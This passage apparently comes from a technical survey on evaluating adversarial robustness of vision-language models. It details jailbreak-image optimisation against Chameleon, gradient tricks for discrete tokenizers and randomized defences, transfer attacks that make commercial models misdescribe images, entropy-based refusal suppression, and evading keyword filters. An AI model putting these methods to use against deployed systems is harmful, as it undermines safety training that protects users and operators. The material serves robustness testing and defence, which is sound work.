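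Rando and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeded at six temperatures, first with the shortcut in place and then with the real tokenizer restored:

| Softmax temperature | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the shortcut | 12.9% | 25.6% | 34.7% | 71.3% | 46.8% | 25.6% |
| With the real tokenizer | 0.0% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 47.5% | 7.8% | 0.0% |

A researcher who tried only a softmax temperature of 1, the usual setting, would have found no images that worked on the real model and could have concluded that Chameleon's tokenizer protects it. Very high temperatures also fail, probably because they give the language model a blend of many tokens that no real image could produce.

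### Scoring the attack on the real model

At the best temperature the two shortcuts look equally good, as long as they stay in place:

| Version | With the shortcut | With the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| 1-hot | 71.3% | 47.5% |

Without any attack, Chameleon gave unsafe replies to 2.5% of the requests, so the embedding shortcut's images were useless against the actual model. The 1-hot shortcut's images still worked for 38 of the 80 requests.

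The two versions probably differ because they can pass different vectors to the language model. The embedding shortcut can output any vector, including ones that match no token, and the search can exploit these. The real tokenizer then replaces them with the nearest codebook entries, which removes the effect. The 1-hot shortcut can only mix the vectors of real tokens, so more of the effect remains when the tokenizer chooses a single token.

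An evaluator has to score an attack on the system people will use, even if the image was computed using approximations. The 71.3% was measured on a Chameleon with its tokenizer swapped out. For the unmodified Chameleon, these tests show an attack success rate of at least 47.5%, which is still high enough to show that the model isn't robust. The paper's headline figure of 72.5% comes from a universal image made with the embedding shortcut, so it presumably also applies to the modified model. Anyone able to swap out the tokenizer could suppress refusals without an image by tampering with the model's internal activations.

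An evaluator who relies on scores measured with the shortcut in place can choose the wrong attack. When Rando and colleagues trained universal images on ten requests and tested them on unseen ones, the embedding version succeeded 72.5% of the time and the 1-hot version 53.8%. An evaluator comparing those figures would have picked the embedding version, the one whose single-request images never worked on the real model.

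The published ablations also don't test the arrangement BPDA suggests, which uses the real tokenizer on the forward pass and the shortcut only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues' experience with other defences suggests that this might do better than 47.5%, but it would have to be run to find out.

The choice of target mattered about as much as the choice of temperature. These results are all with the shortcut in place:

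| Target | Embedding | 1-hot |
|---|---|---|
| A single word of agreement | 18.8% | 13.8% |
| Agreement that restates the request | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| The same, plus a penalty on the first word of a refusal | 66.3% | 44.3% |

The gain from restating the request fits the earlier results on adapter-based models, where one badly chosen phrase hid most of a model's weakness. The penalty made the attack worse, even though the attacker wants to avoid refusals. A failed attack on an early-fusion model could therefore be due to the stand-in, its temperature or the target text, and an evaluator would have to vary all three before attributing any robustness to the tokenizer.

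### Newer models with discrete tokens

The method also works on tokenizers published since Chameleon, at least for causing wrong answers. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the straight-through estimator, with the real rounding step on the forward pass, to attack two families of models from 2025. FuseLIP turns images and text into vectors for classification and search, and uses the TiTok tokenizer. Its average accuracy on four image sets fell from 77.3% to 4.0% at ε = 2/255 and 0.6% at 4/255. UniTok's average accuracy, when it was used directly as a classifier, fell from 84.1% to 0.0% at 2/255.

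The 6.4% accuracy already given for UniTok-MLLM, the VLM built on UniTok, comes from combining 100 steps of APGD against the correct answer with two targeted attacks that each pushed the model towards a fixed wrong word. The identity function worked well enough as a stand-in here, and it requires no trained network or temperature tuning.

Even with straight-through gradients, rounding can weaken attacks that use loss values to guide the search. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried an attack that pushes an image's vectors away from their original values. The surrogate gradient was the same whether they measured the distance before or after rounding. However, APGD compares loss values to pick the best image so far, and after rounding those values stay flat and then jump. At ε = 4/255, the smaller FuseLIP model kept 37.8% accuracy when they measured the distance before rounding and 50.2% when they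 measured it after.

These experiments test whether images can cause wrong answers or attacker-chosen captions, but not whether they can overcome refusals. The main evidence on jailbreak images for early-fusion models is still the work on Chameleon. Attackers can evidently get gradients through newer tokenizers, but it is uncertain how well newer models' safety training resists the resulting images.

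Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Q-MLLM*, take the opposite view and add a codebook to an adapter-based model as a defence. The model replaces each of its 576 visual tokens with the nearest of 16,000 codebook entries. The universal-image attack of Niu and colleagues got no unsafe replies from it, even with no limit on the pixel changes. The same attack got unsafe replies from an ordinary LLaVA-1.5 for about 74% of requests. Zhao, Li and colleagues credit the codebook with blocking the gradient path the attack needs.

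Their loss curves are consistent with that explanation. On LLaVA-1.5 the attack's loss fell steadily. With the codebook and a step size of 1/255, it fell for about 250 iterations and then stopped. With a step size of 0.5/255, the loss hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to steps too small to move a vector from one codebook entry to the next.

A poor gradient would also stall the loss on a model that isn't robust. Zhao and colleagues approximated gradients through the codebook to train the layer in front of it. An attacker with the weights could use the same approximation, but the paper reports no attack designed around BPDA or any other surrogate gradient. It also leaves attacks based on random search for future work, while arguing that they would be difficult because the attacker has only 16,000 codebook entries to work with. This restricts the attacker less than it sounds,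 because 576 positions with 16,000 options each allow about $10^{2421}$ combinations, although a real image can't necessarily produce all of them.

UniTok's collapse under straight-through attacks shows that a codebook alone does not always protect a model. Q-MLLM's perfect score is therefore evidence that it resists one standard attack, but little evidence of how it would perform against an adaptive attack.

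### Averaging over random choices

Some defences resize the image by a random amount, switch off random parts of the network or rephrase the question at random. The attacker can usually find out how the defence makes these choices but not which ones it will make next time. An image that works for one draw may fail for another. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for an image that works on average. If $t$ is a random transformation from a distribution $T$, the attacker minimises

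$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L(f(t(x)))\right]$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from $K$ random draws:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L(f(t(x)))\right] \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(f(t_k(x)))$$

Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed across random draws, with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single draw gives the attacker the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging five draws raises this to 67%, twenty to 81% and a hundred to 98%.

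Each draw needs its own forward and backward pass through the model, so a step with twenty draws takes about twenty times as much compute as an ordinary step. The noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so twenty draws make it about 4.5 times smaller. Extra draws also multiply the number of queries needed by attackers who can only query the model. In the tests reported in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), 1,000 iterations of a query attack took 5,000 queries with five draws per iteration and 10,000 with ten.

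The extra computation has often been worthwhile. One defence that Athalye and colleagues examined switches off neurons at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step based on a single draw. With ten draws per step and many steps, accuracy fell to 0% with perturbations of about 8/255. Another defence resizes each image at random and pads it to a fixed size. Its designers called an attack on the full range of sizes and positions "computationally impossible", and their strongest attack, which used a small fixed set, left 32.8% accuracy. EOT drew from the full range and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an image as successful only if it fooled the model in all ten of ten trials.

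Random resizing is still used as a defence. *MOAT* (2026) applies it against images designed to make vision models waste computation, and argues that an adaptive attacker would need EOT, which makes the attack slower and requires more compute. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this kind of argument, writing that taking ten seconds to break instead of one does not make a defence more robust. The extra time and compute may still matter to a company worried about casual attackers, but they shouldn't affect a measurement of robust accuracy.

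The number of draws needed depends on the defence. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that increasing the draws from five to twenty lowered a random defence's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points at ε = 1/255 and by about 19 points at 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, 6.3 points of that drop came between ten and twenty draws. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), by contrast, five draws gave most of the benefit, and ten added little except running time. A number taken from another paper could therefore be far too low. An evaluator can keep adding draws until accuracy stops falling, and report the accuracy at each number of draws.

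### Random wording and combined defences

In a VLM, the random part can be the text. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, defend LLaVA by rewriting the user's question in five ways, splitting each version into three simpler questions and taking a vote on the answers. For their adaptive attack, they averaged the loss over random paraphrases $p$, random decompositions $d$ or both:

$$\max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{p,d}\left[L(f_{\text{PDA}}(x + \delta; p, d), y)\right]$$

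The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's remaining accuracy on ImageNet-D, an image recognition test, and VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs. The plain PGD attack used ε = 2/255.

| Attack | ImageNet-D, no defence | ImageNet-D, PDA | VQA-v2, no defence | VQA-v2, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 25% | 57% | 45% | 75% |
| EOT over paraphrases | 20% | 53% | 41% | 72% |
| EOT over decompositions | 23% | 55% | 40% | 70% |
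| EOT over both | 21% | 54% | 42% | 74% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the defence holds up, since EOT took away no more than five points. However, the undefended model lost about as much, so the images may have been slightly stronger in general without exploiting anything specific to the defence. Oddly, averaging over both sources of randomness matches the defence most closely, but on each test it did worse than averaging over just one. More randomness makes the gradient noisier, so the joint attack may have needed more draws.

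PDA also has a step without a usable gradient. It uses GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model, to combine the answers to the simpler questions, and an outside attacker can't differentiate through that model. The attack must either leave this step out of the gradient or use a differentiable substitute for it, and a poor substitute could make the defence look stronger than it is.

When a defence is both random and non-differentiable, attackers combine the two methods by using BPDA within each draw and averaging the gradients across draws. Athalye and colleagues did this against image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images, some chosen at random. The strongest defences in that group kept over 60% accuracy in their original tests, but the combined attack reduced this to 0%. More recent papers use the same combination on VLMs and their encoders. *Diffusion-based Cumulative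 Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025), for example, uses it to test a random image-cleaning step.

An attack tailored to one system should be judged on that system, because its images can be weaker against other systems. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) describes a combined attack on a version of CLIP defended by random crops, resizes and flips. The resulting images lowered the original CLIP's accuracy noticeably less than ordinary adversarial images did, although that model still got fewer than 3% of them right.

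EOT also doesn't find the worst image for each random draw, so an attacker who knew the next draw could do better. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes EOT as a kind of transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against the average of many versions of the defence and then faces only one. If a defence draws fresh random numbers for each input and keeps them secret, the attacker can't know the draw, so accuracy averaged over new draws is the fair measure. If the random numbers are fixed or predictable, the evaluator should attack the actual draw.

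For jailbreaks, even the average success rate can understate the danger, since a malicious user can send the same image again. If an image works on 30% of independent draws, the chance that it works at least once in ten attempts is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. A third party who plants an image on a web page may get only one attempt per visitor, so 30% is the relevant figure for that attacker.

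## Attacking the vision encoder and transferring images to other models

An attacker can target a VLM's vision encoder without running the language model. In an adapter-based VLM, the language model receives a picture only as vectors from the encoder, so corrupting those vectors corrupts what it writes about the picture. Many VLMs use a public encoder, so an attacker often doesn't need access to the rest of the model. Images made with public encoders also work on closed commercial models, although they change how a model describes a picture far more reliably than which requests it refuses.

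### Pushing the image's features away

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, compare the encoder's output for the altered image with its output for the original. Let $f(x)$ stand for the vectors that the encoder produces for the patches of an image $x$. The attack looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget that minimises

$$L_{\text{away}}(\delta) = \cos\left(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\right)$$

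The cosine is 1 when the two outputs point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The attack uses PGD as before, but the gradient passes only through the encoder. At the original image the cosine is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero and PGD would never move. The attack therefore has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image.

The attack's effect depends on which vectors it pushes. Besides the patch vectors, CLIP outputs a class token, a vector that summarises the whole picture. Earlier attacks aimed at the class token, but LLaVA and similar models pass the patch vectors to the language model instead. Mei and colleagues tested both targets on LLaVA-1.5-7B using CIDEr, a score that compares captions with ones written by people. The model scored 115.5 on clean images. At ε = 2/255, pushing the class token away lowered the score to 43.6, and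 pushing the patch vectors away lowered it to 10.8. Replacing the cosine with Euclidean distance left it at 46.9. A weak choice of vector or distance would thus have made an undefended model score about four times as high under attack.

### Why one image works with many prompts

The loss doesn't depend on the prompt or the reply. The encoder processes the image without using the question, so the model receives the same corrupted vectors for every question about that image.

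The damage still has to get through the connector. If the connector is a single matrix $W$, Mei and colleagues show that

$$\lVert \Delta h \rVert \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\, \lVert \Delta f \rVert$$

where $\Delta f$ is the change in the encoder's output, $\Delta h$ is the change in the visual tokens, and $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If that factor is 0.5, a change of size 10 in the encoder's output becomes a change of at least 5 in what the language model receives. The bound guarantees that a change arrives, but not that the answer will be wrong. It also says nothing useful about a connector that averages neighbouring vectors, as Gemma 3's does, because changes in opposite directions can then cancel out.

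*Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents VT-Attack, which adds up three losses. The first pushes each patch vector away from its original value. The second groups the original vectors into clusters, which tend to correspond to objects or regions, and pushes each vector away from the centre of its original cluster. The third pushes the class token away from CLIP's vector for a caption of the picture.

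To see whether the images depended on the prompt, Wang and colleagues asked a VLM called Otter for captions, answers to general questions and detailed descriptions, with ten prompts for each task. They checked the replies by hand and counted an attack as successful if the reply didn't match the picture:

| Change to the image (up to 8/255) | Captions | General questions | Detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
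| Slight random noise | 8.9% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Attack through the whole model | 81.2% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| VT-Attack | 91.4% | 71.5% | 82.8% |

The attack through the whole model spoiled captions but was barely better than random noise on the other two tasks, while VT-Attack worked on all three. An evaluator who computes images for one task and tests them on another could easily mistake the first attack's weakness for the model's robustness.

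The same images also transfer between VLMs that share an encoder. LLaVA, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter and OpenFlamingo have different connectors and language models, but all use OpenAI's CLIP. Images computed using only that encoder made all four models' captions match the pictures much less closely.

VEAttack harms some tasks more than others. Across three VLMs at ε = 4/255, it lowered the average caption score from 104.8 to 5.8 and accuracy on questions about text in pictures from 33.3% to 8.1%. Accuracy on VQAv2, which asks questions about photographs, fell proportionally less, from 66.2% to 36.3%. Mei and colleagues found that the model pays more attention to the prompt's wording and less to the image when answering questions than when writing captions. A model can also guess many answers without seeing the picture, so the remaining 36.3% accuracy may have little to do with robust vision.

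A model that survives an encoder-only attack may still fail when an attacker with all the weights uses gradients from the rest of the model. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a white-box combination of attacks reduced accuracy on the text-reading questions to zero, while the encoder-only VEAttack left it at about 10% but took a fraction of the running time. In *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues also call perturbing the encoder alone a limited test of robustness, and instead attack the alignment between the encoder and the language model.

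### When the target has a different encoder

Adversarial images that change one encoder's features much often have little effect on another encoder. Mei and colleagues computed images on ordinary CLIP and on TeCoA and FARE, two versions of CLIP trained on adversarial images. They measured caption scores on LLaVA with each of the three encoders, and on two VLMs with other encoders. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the LLaVA models and 16/255 for the others.

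| Images computed on | LLaVA, CLIP | LLaVA, TeCoA | LLaVA, FARE | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 101.4 |

Adversarial images made on ordinary CLIP lower LLaVA's caption score with FARE only from 102.4 to 100.4. A test using only those images would therefore make FARE look almost immune. Images computed on FARE itself lower the score to 48.6. Images computed on TeCoA lower it to 25.1, so even the direct attack on FARE had not found the worst images within the budget.

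Images made by attacking the two hardened encoders also transferred better to MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL than images made by attacking ordinary CLIP. Mei and colleagues' explanation is that superficial patterns can fool ordinary CLIP without affecting other encoders. A hardened encoder resists those patterns, so the attack has to make larger changes, which also affect other encoders.

### Pulling the image towards another picture

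An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can choose a target picture and pull the image's features towards it. To make the result work on unseen models, the attacker usually averages over several public encoders. If $g_m(x)$ is the vector with which encoder $m$ summarises an image, the loss to minimise over $M$ encoders is

$$L_{\text{towards}}(\delta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\left(g_m(x+\delta),\, g_m(x_{\text{target}})\right)$$

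For instance, $x$ might be a photograph of a panda and $x_{\text{target}}$ a photograph of a dog. To a person, the altered image still looks like a panda with some noise, but its vectors resemble those of the dog photograph.

M-Attack, published in March 2025, showed how well this could work on commercial models. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used three versions of CLIP and added random cropping. At each step, they cut out a random part of the altered image, enlarged it to full size and pulled it towards the target. Successive crops overlap, so the attack has to put recognisable traces of the target into many regions of the image, especially near the centre.

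Without crops, the altered image came closer to the target on the encoders used for the attack but fooled other models less often. A low loss on those encoders is therefore a poor guide to whether an image will transfer. The attack can exploit quirks of the encoders it runs on, and crops make this harder. Using several encoders also helped, and success fell by about 40% with only one.

With a budget of 16/255, M-Attack's success rate over 100 images was 95% against both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% against the reasoning model o1, 78% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That budget is fairly large, and the results depended heavily on it. At 4/255, the rate was 26% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude. The definition of success was also generous. A judge model had to rate the captions of the altered image and the target picture as more than 0.3 similar on a scale from 0 to 1. On GPT-4o,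 only 13% of captions contained every keyword the researchers had listed for the target.

### Closed models in 2026

Newer attacks transfer to newer models at high rates under a stricter definition of success. The attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) matches both the whole altered image and its parts to a target image. It groups each image's patch vectors into ten clusters and pairs the altered image's clusters with similar ones in the target. Where a cluster has no good counterpart, the attack relaxes the pairing, because a forced match might exist only in one encoder. It also varies brightness and colour during the search.

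Jia and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.5 and used 1,000 pairs of pictures. They ran M-Attack again for comparison, with the same five public encoders, the same budget of 16/255 and the same number of steps:

| Model | M-Attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 77.6% |
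| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 82.2% |
| Average | 34.8% | 75.0% |

Testing these models with M-Attack alone would have revealed less than half of the successes that another attack could achieve with the same encoders and budget. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues also tested attacks on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Their own attack had an average success rate of 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for the strongest earlier attack.

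In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a later generation of models with the same 0.5 threshold. Their strongest attack, which refines a perturbation proposed by a trained network, succeeded on 36.8% of image pairs against GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% against Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% against Claude Opus 5.5. On less conventional photographs from the ObjectNet dataset, the rates were 17.3%, 36.1% and 49.6%. The two studies used different images and judges, so the lower figures do not show that closed models have become more robust.

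In 2025, OpenAI's models were the easiest to fool and Anthropic's the hardest. Both 2026 studies found the reverse, with the Claude Opus models the easiest to fool and the GPT models the hardest. The companies don't publish the details of their vision systems, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT models now resist adversarial images better in general or merely differ more from the public encoders.

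Most of these tests send images through a developer API, but the images can also work in consumer products. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from the browser versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, including an altered panda image that all three described as a dog. These examples were selected, so they don't measure how often the attack succeeds.

### The failure to transfer jailbreak images

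Jailbreak images have a very different transfer record. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built. They used the target-text loss to optimize universal images, in some experiments against several models at once. A judge model then rated how harmful and how useful the replies were.

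Direct attacks succeeded on every targeted VLM, usually within 500 gradient steps. The same images had little or no effect on any other VLM, regardless of whether the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, or whether the language model had gone through safety training. Attacking eight VLMs at once took about as many steps as attacking one and produced images that worked on all eight, but still on no model outside the group.

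To find out how similar models must be for an adversarial image to transfer, Schaeffer and colleagues trained four VLMs with the same encoder, language model and initial connector on overlapping data. An image made on one raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Further training of a single model also weakened the effect. An image that scored about 87.5% on a model after one pass through the training data scored about 40% after three passes, when the score without any attack was about 30%.

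Images transferred strongly only when they were made by attacking eight close relatives of the target model together. Even these images failed against one target, whose developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model. Most of its relatives had gone through only the joint stage.

One explanation they suggest is that images leave the attacker too much freedom. There are about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible 512 × 512 images, but only about $10^{104}$ possible 20-token strings from a large vocabulary. The search can therefore easily find an image that works on eight models at once by exploiting eight unrelated weaknesses, and a ninth model may have none of them.

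Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible, and that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks. Their evidence is a series of failed attacks and, like any such evidence, cannot rule out that another attack would succeed.

### Changing what a model sees and changing what it refuses

VT-Attack's images worked across VLMs that shared an encoder, but Schaeffer and colleagues' images didn't. The two results are compatible because the attacks have different aims.

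To make a model call a panda a dog, an attacker needs the vision encoder to turn a picture of a panda into vectors that mean "dog". Encoders trained on photographs and captions all learn to represent dogs, so if several public encoders represent an image as a dog, there is a good chance that a private encoder will too. The language model then works normally and describes a dog. Its safety training doesn't prevent this because describing a dog isn't something it was trained to refuse.

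A jailbreak image has to change how the language model responds to a request that it has understood. No ordinary photograph means "comply with the next request", so encoders have no shared feature for the attacker to imitate. Instead, the attacker's search finds vectors that happen to push one language model away from refusing when they pass through one particular connector. Another connector converts the same picture into different inputs for the language model, and the effect disappears. The failed transfer to the model with the separately trained connector fits this account well, because that model had the same encoder and original language model as the one attacked.

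*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested two kinds of attack on image classifiers. Attacks that altered the input's pixels often transferred to other classifiers. Attacks that altered one classifier's internal representation of the input succeeded on that classifier but showed little or no sign of transferring. A jailbreak image is more like the second kind, because it reaches the language model as vectors in that model's own internal space rather than as words that all models process alike.

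A high transfer rate for false captions therefore does not imply a high jailbreak rate. A model that labels 75% of altered panda images as dogs might still refuse every harmful request paired with one. False captions can do harm without a jailbreak, for instance when a shopping assistant misreads a product photograph.

### Attempts to make jailbreak images transfer

Cui and colleagues tried to overcome the negative result with UltraBreak, the universal attack described earlier that rewards replies close in meaning to the target. They computed an image using Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on five other open VLMs. On average, it succeeded on 71.1% of the SafeBench requests and 52.2% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 40.6% and 6.0% without an attack.

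The text that UltraBreak adds to each request may account for part of this. For four of the five models, Cui and colleagues report what the text achieved alone. On AdvBench, the results were:

| Model | No attack | Added text only | Added text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

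The image contributed almost nothing to the attack's success on LLaVA-1.6 but accounted for nearly all of it on the other three models. The results on those three are clear evidence that a jailbreak image can transfer between VLM families.

The features that allowed the image to transfer are consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation. Success on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 35.8% to 2.3% without the random shifts, rotations and smoothing, which restrict the images the search can use. It was 2.9% with those restrictions but with the usual loss, which targets an exact wording. Restricting the images or changing the loss alone would have produced something close to the earlier failure.

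The restrictions also changed how the images looked. Under random transformations, shapes resembling letters appeared in what would otherwise have been noise. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer because most VLMs are trained to read text. FigStep, an older attack that needs no gradients and puts part of the request into the picture as writing, averaged 66.5% on SafeBench across the same five models. A jailbreak image may thus transfer best when it works partly through something that every VLM can recognize. If so, changing what a model sees is not completely separate from changing what it refuses.

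The gains were much smaller against closed models. UltraBreak raised the success rate from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. These are small, inexpensive models that are now well out of date. Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had about 50 requests, so each gain is five to seven more successes. Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests. They also don't report what the added text achieved on its own on these models, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the image. Among open models, they found that transfer was weaker to larger targets and stronger when they computed the image on a larger model.

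He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Break the Brake, Not the Wheel*, drop the target reply altogether and maximise entropy. For a model that gives the possible next tokens probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is low when one token dominates and high when the probabilities are spread evenly. Suppose a model is about to refuse and gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.99 and one alternative 0.01. The entropy is 0.056, and an even split would raise it to 0.69. An attack that raises the entropy at this point makes the refusal less certain without specifying what should replace it.

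The approach is relevant to transfer because an exact target is one thing an image can overfit to, as UltraBreak's results show. However, a flatter, higher-entropy distribution could produce either a helpful answer or nonsense, so a test of such an attack has to check that the replies do what the requests asked.

### What a test on a closed system can establish

A successful transfer attack on a closed system shows that, on the day of the test, someone without access to the weights could produce an image that made the whole system fail, including any filters around the model. For image recognition, the 2026 results show that a person with a few public encoders can make leading commercial models misdescribe a large share of pictures.

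A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. Schaeffer and colleagues broke every VLM they attacked directly, including ones that transferred images had failed to break. On SafeBench, the older UMK attack almost always worked on Qwen2-VL, where Cui and colleagues computed it, but it succeeded only 0.6% of the time on Qwen-VL-Chat. UltraBreak, also computed on Qwen2-VL, succeeded 72.7% of the time on Qwen-VL-Chat. A tester who used only UMK could have concluded that Qwen-VL-Chat was very safe. Defences tested only with transferred images may also be weaker than they appear.

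Filters make failures even harder to interpret. A commercial product may resize the picture, screen the request, run the model and screen the reply, but an outside tester sees only the final text. If a jailbreak fails, the image may have lost its effect during resizing, a filter may have recognised the request, the model may have refused, or a second filter may have removed a harmful answer. Cui and colleagues changed their added text for the closed models to avoid keyword filters. Tests with false captions avoid most of this uncertainty because a description of a dog contains nothing for a filter to block, but for the same reason they reveal almost nothing about the filters.

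If a stored set of adversarial images stops working after a company releases a new version of its model, the new version may be more robust or may simply be different. Schaeffer and colleagues' images lost most of their effect after the model was trained for two more passes through ordinary data, with no defence added. To distinguish the two cases, a tester would have to compute new images against models that resemble the new version, and an outsider may have no such models.

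The company itself has the weights, so it can avoid most of these problems by running a white-box attack on the complete system, with the filters both on and off.

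## Deciding whether an attack has succeeded

An attack's measured success rate depends on the attack, the model and the rule for counting successes. Some rules count any change in the model's reply, while others count only replies that give the attacker what they wanted. Papers that use different rules can report very different success rates for equally robust models.

### Measures that give different rates

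Wrong answers are the easiest to count, because an evaluator can compare each reply with a known correct answer. Robust accuracy relies on this comparison, and a language model can make it reliably. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a judge model given the picture, the question and the correct answer agreed with human markers on 99% of 300 items. Simple text matching is enough if the question calls for a fixed reply. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), the VLMs had to say whether a text matched an image, and an attack counted as successful if the reply contained the label for a mismatch.

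Captions have no single correct wording, so an attack's success rate depends on which judge model rates their similarity (from 0 to 1) and on the threshold for success. Shahgir and colleagues had two judge models score the same 36,000 pairs of captions. The scores were closely correlated (0.937), but one judge's were 0.116 higher on average. At a threshold of 0.5, one attack's success rate was 72.6% under the stricter judge and 82.4% under the more lenient one. The gap was wider on ObjectNet photographs (53.6% and 68.6%).

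For jailbreaks, the cheapest method is to search for stock refusal phrases and count every reply without one as a success. A judge model can instead read the request and the reply, or people can do so. Suppose an attack produces these 100 replies (the numbers are invented):

| Reply | Number | Keyword search | Judge model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in a stock phrase | 40 | No | No | No |
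| Refusal in other words | 15 | Success | No | No |
| Description of the picture, no answer | 10 | Success | No | No |
| Gibberish | 5 | Success | Success | No |
| Agreement to help, then nothing useful | 10 | Success | Success | No |
| Apology, then real help | 5 | No | No | Success |
| Real help | 15 | Success | Success | Success |
| **Success rate** | | **55%** | **30%** | **20%** |

People also disagree with each other, though usually less. In *Reading Scene States* (2026), three annotators marked 50 replies from a VLM and found success rates between 76% and 82%. The rate was 80% by their majority verdict and 72% by the judge model's. The judge differed from the majority on four replies, which accounts for the whole 8-point gap, so all four were successes that the judge missed.

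### How judges go wrong

Precision and recall describe a judge's errors. Precision is the share of the replies it flags that are real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that it flags. The judge in the invented example flagged 30 replies, 15 of them correctly, and there were 20 real successes, so its precision was 50% and its recall was 75%.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both for four judges on 596 replies from text models that people had already labelled. Gao's figures imply that people considered about 270 of the replies harmful, or 45%. They also imply the success rate that each judge would have reported:

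| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The first judge is a model trained for this task, and the others are small chat models given a short instruction. Gao did not tune the instruction, so larger models or better prompts might do much better. Still, depending on the judge, the same replies could have supported a claim that an attack works half the time or almost never.

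Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false alarms but doesn't restore the successes that the judge missed. To do both, an evaluator also has to divide by recall:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

In the invented example, multiplying 30% by 0.5 gives 15%, and dividing that by 0.75 gives the correct 20%.

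Whether false alarms or missed jailbreaks are the safer error depends on what the evaluator wants to show. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes choosing a judge that rarely labels harmless replies as jailbreaks, even if it misses some real ones. That choice is cautious in a paper about an attack but incautious in a paper about a defence, because every missed jailbreak makes the defence look better.

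False alarms matter more as real successes become rarer. Suppose a judge flags 90% of real successes and 5% of all other replies. If an attack succeeds 60% of the time on an undefended model, the measured rate is 56%, and 96% of the judge's flags are correct. If a defence lowers the true rate to 2%, the measured rate is 6.7%, and only about 27% of the flags are correct. An evaluator who corrected the defended model's measured rate using the judge's precision on the undefended model would still get more than three times the true rate.

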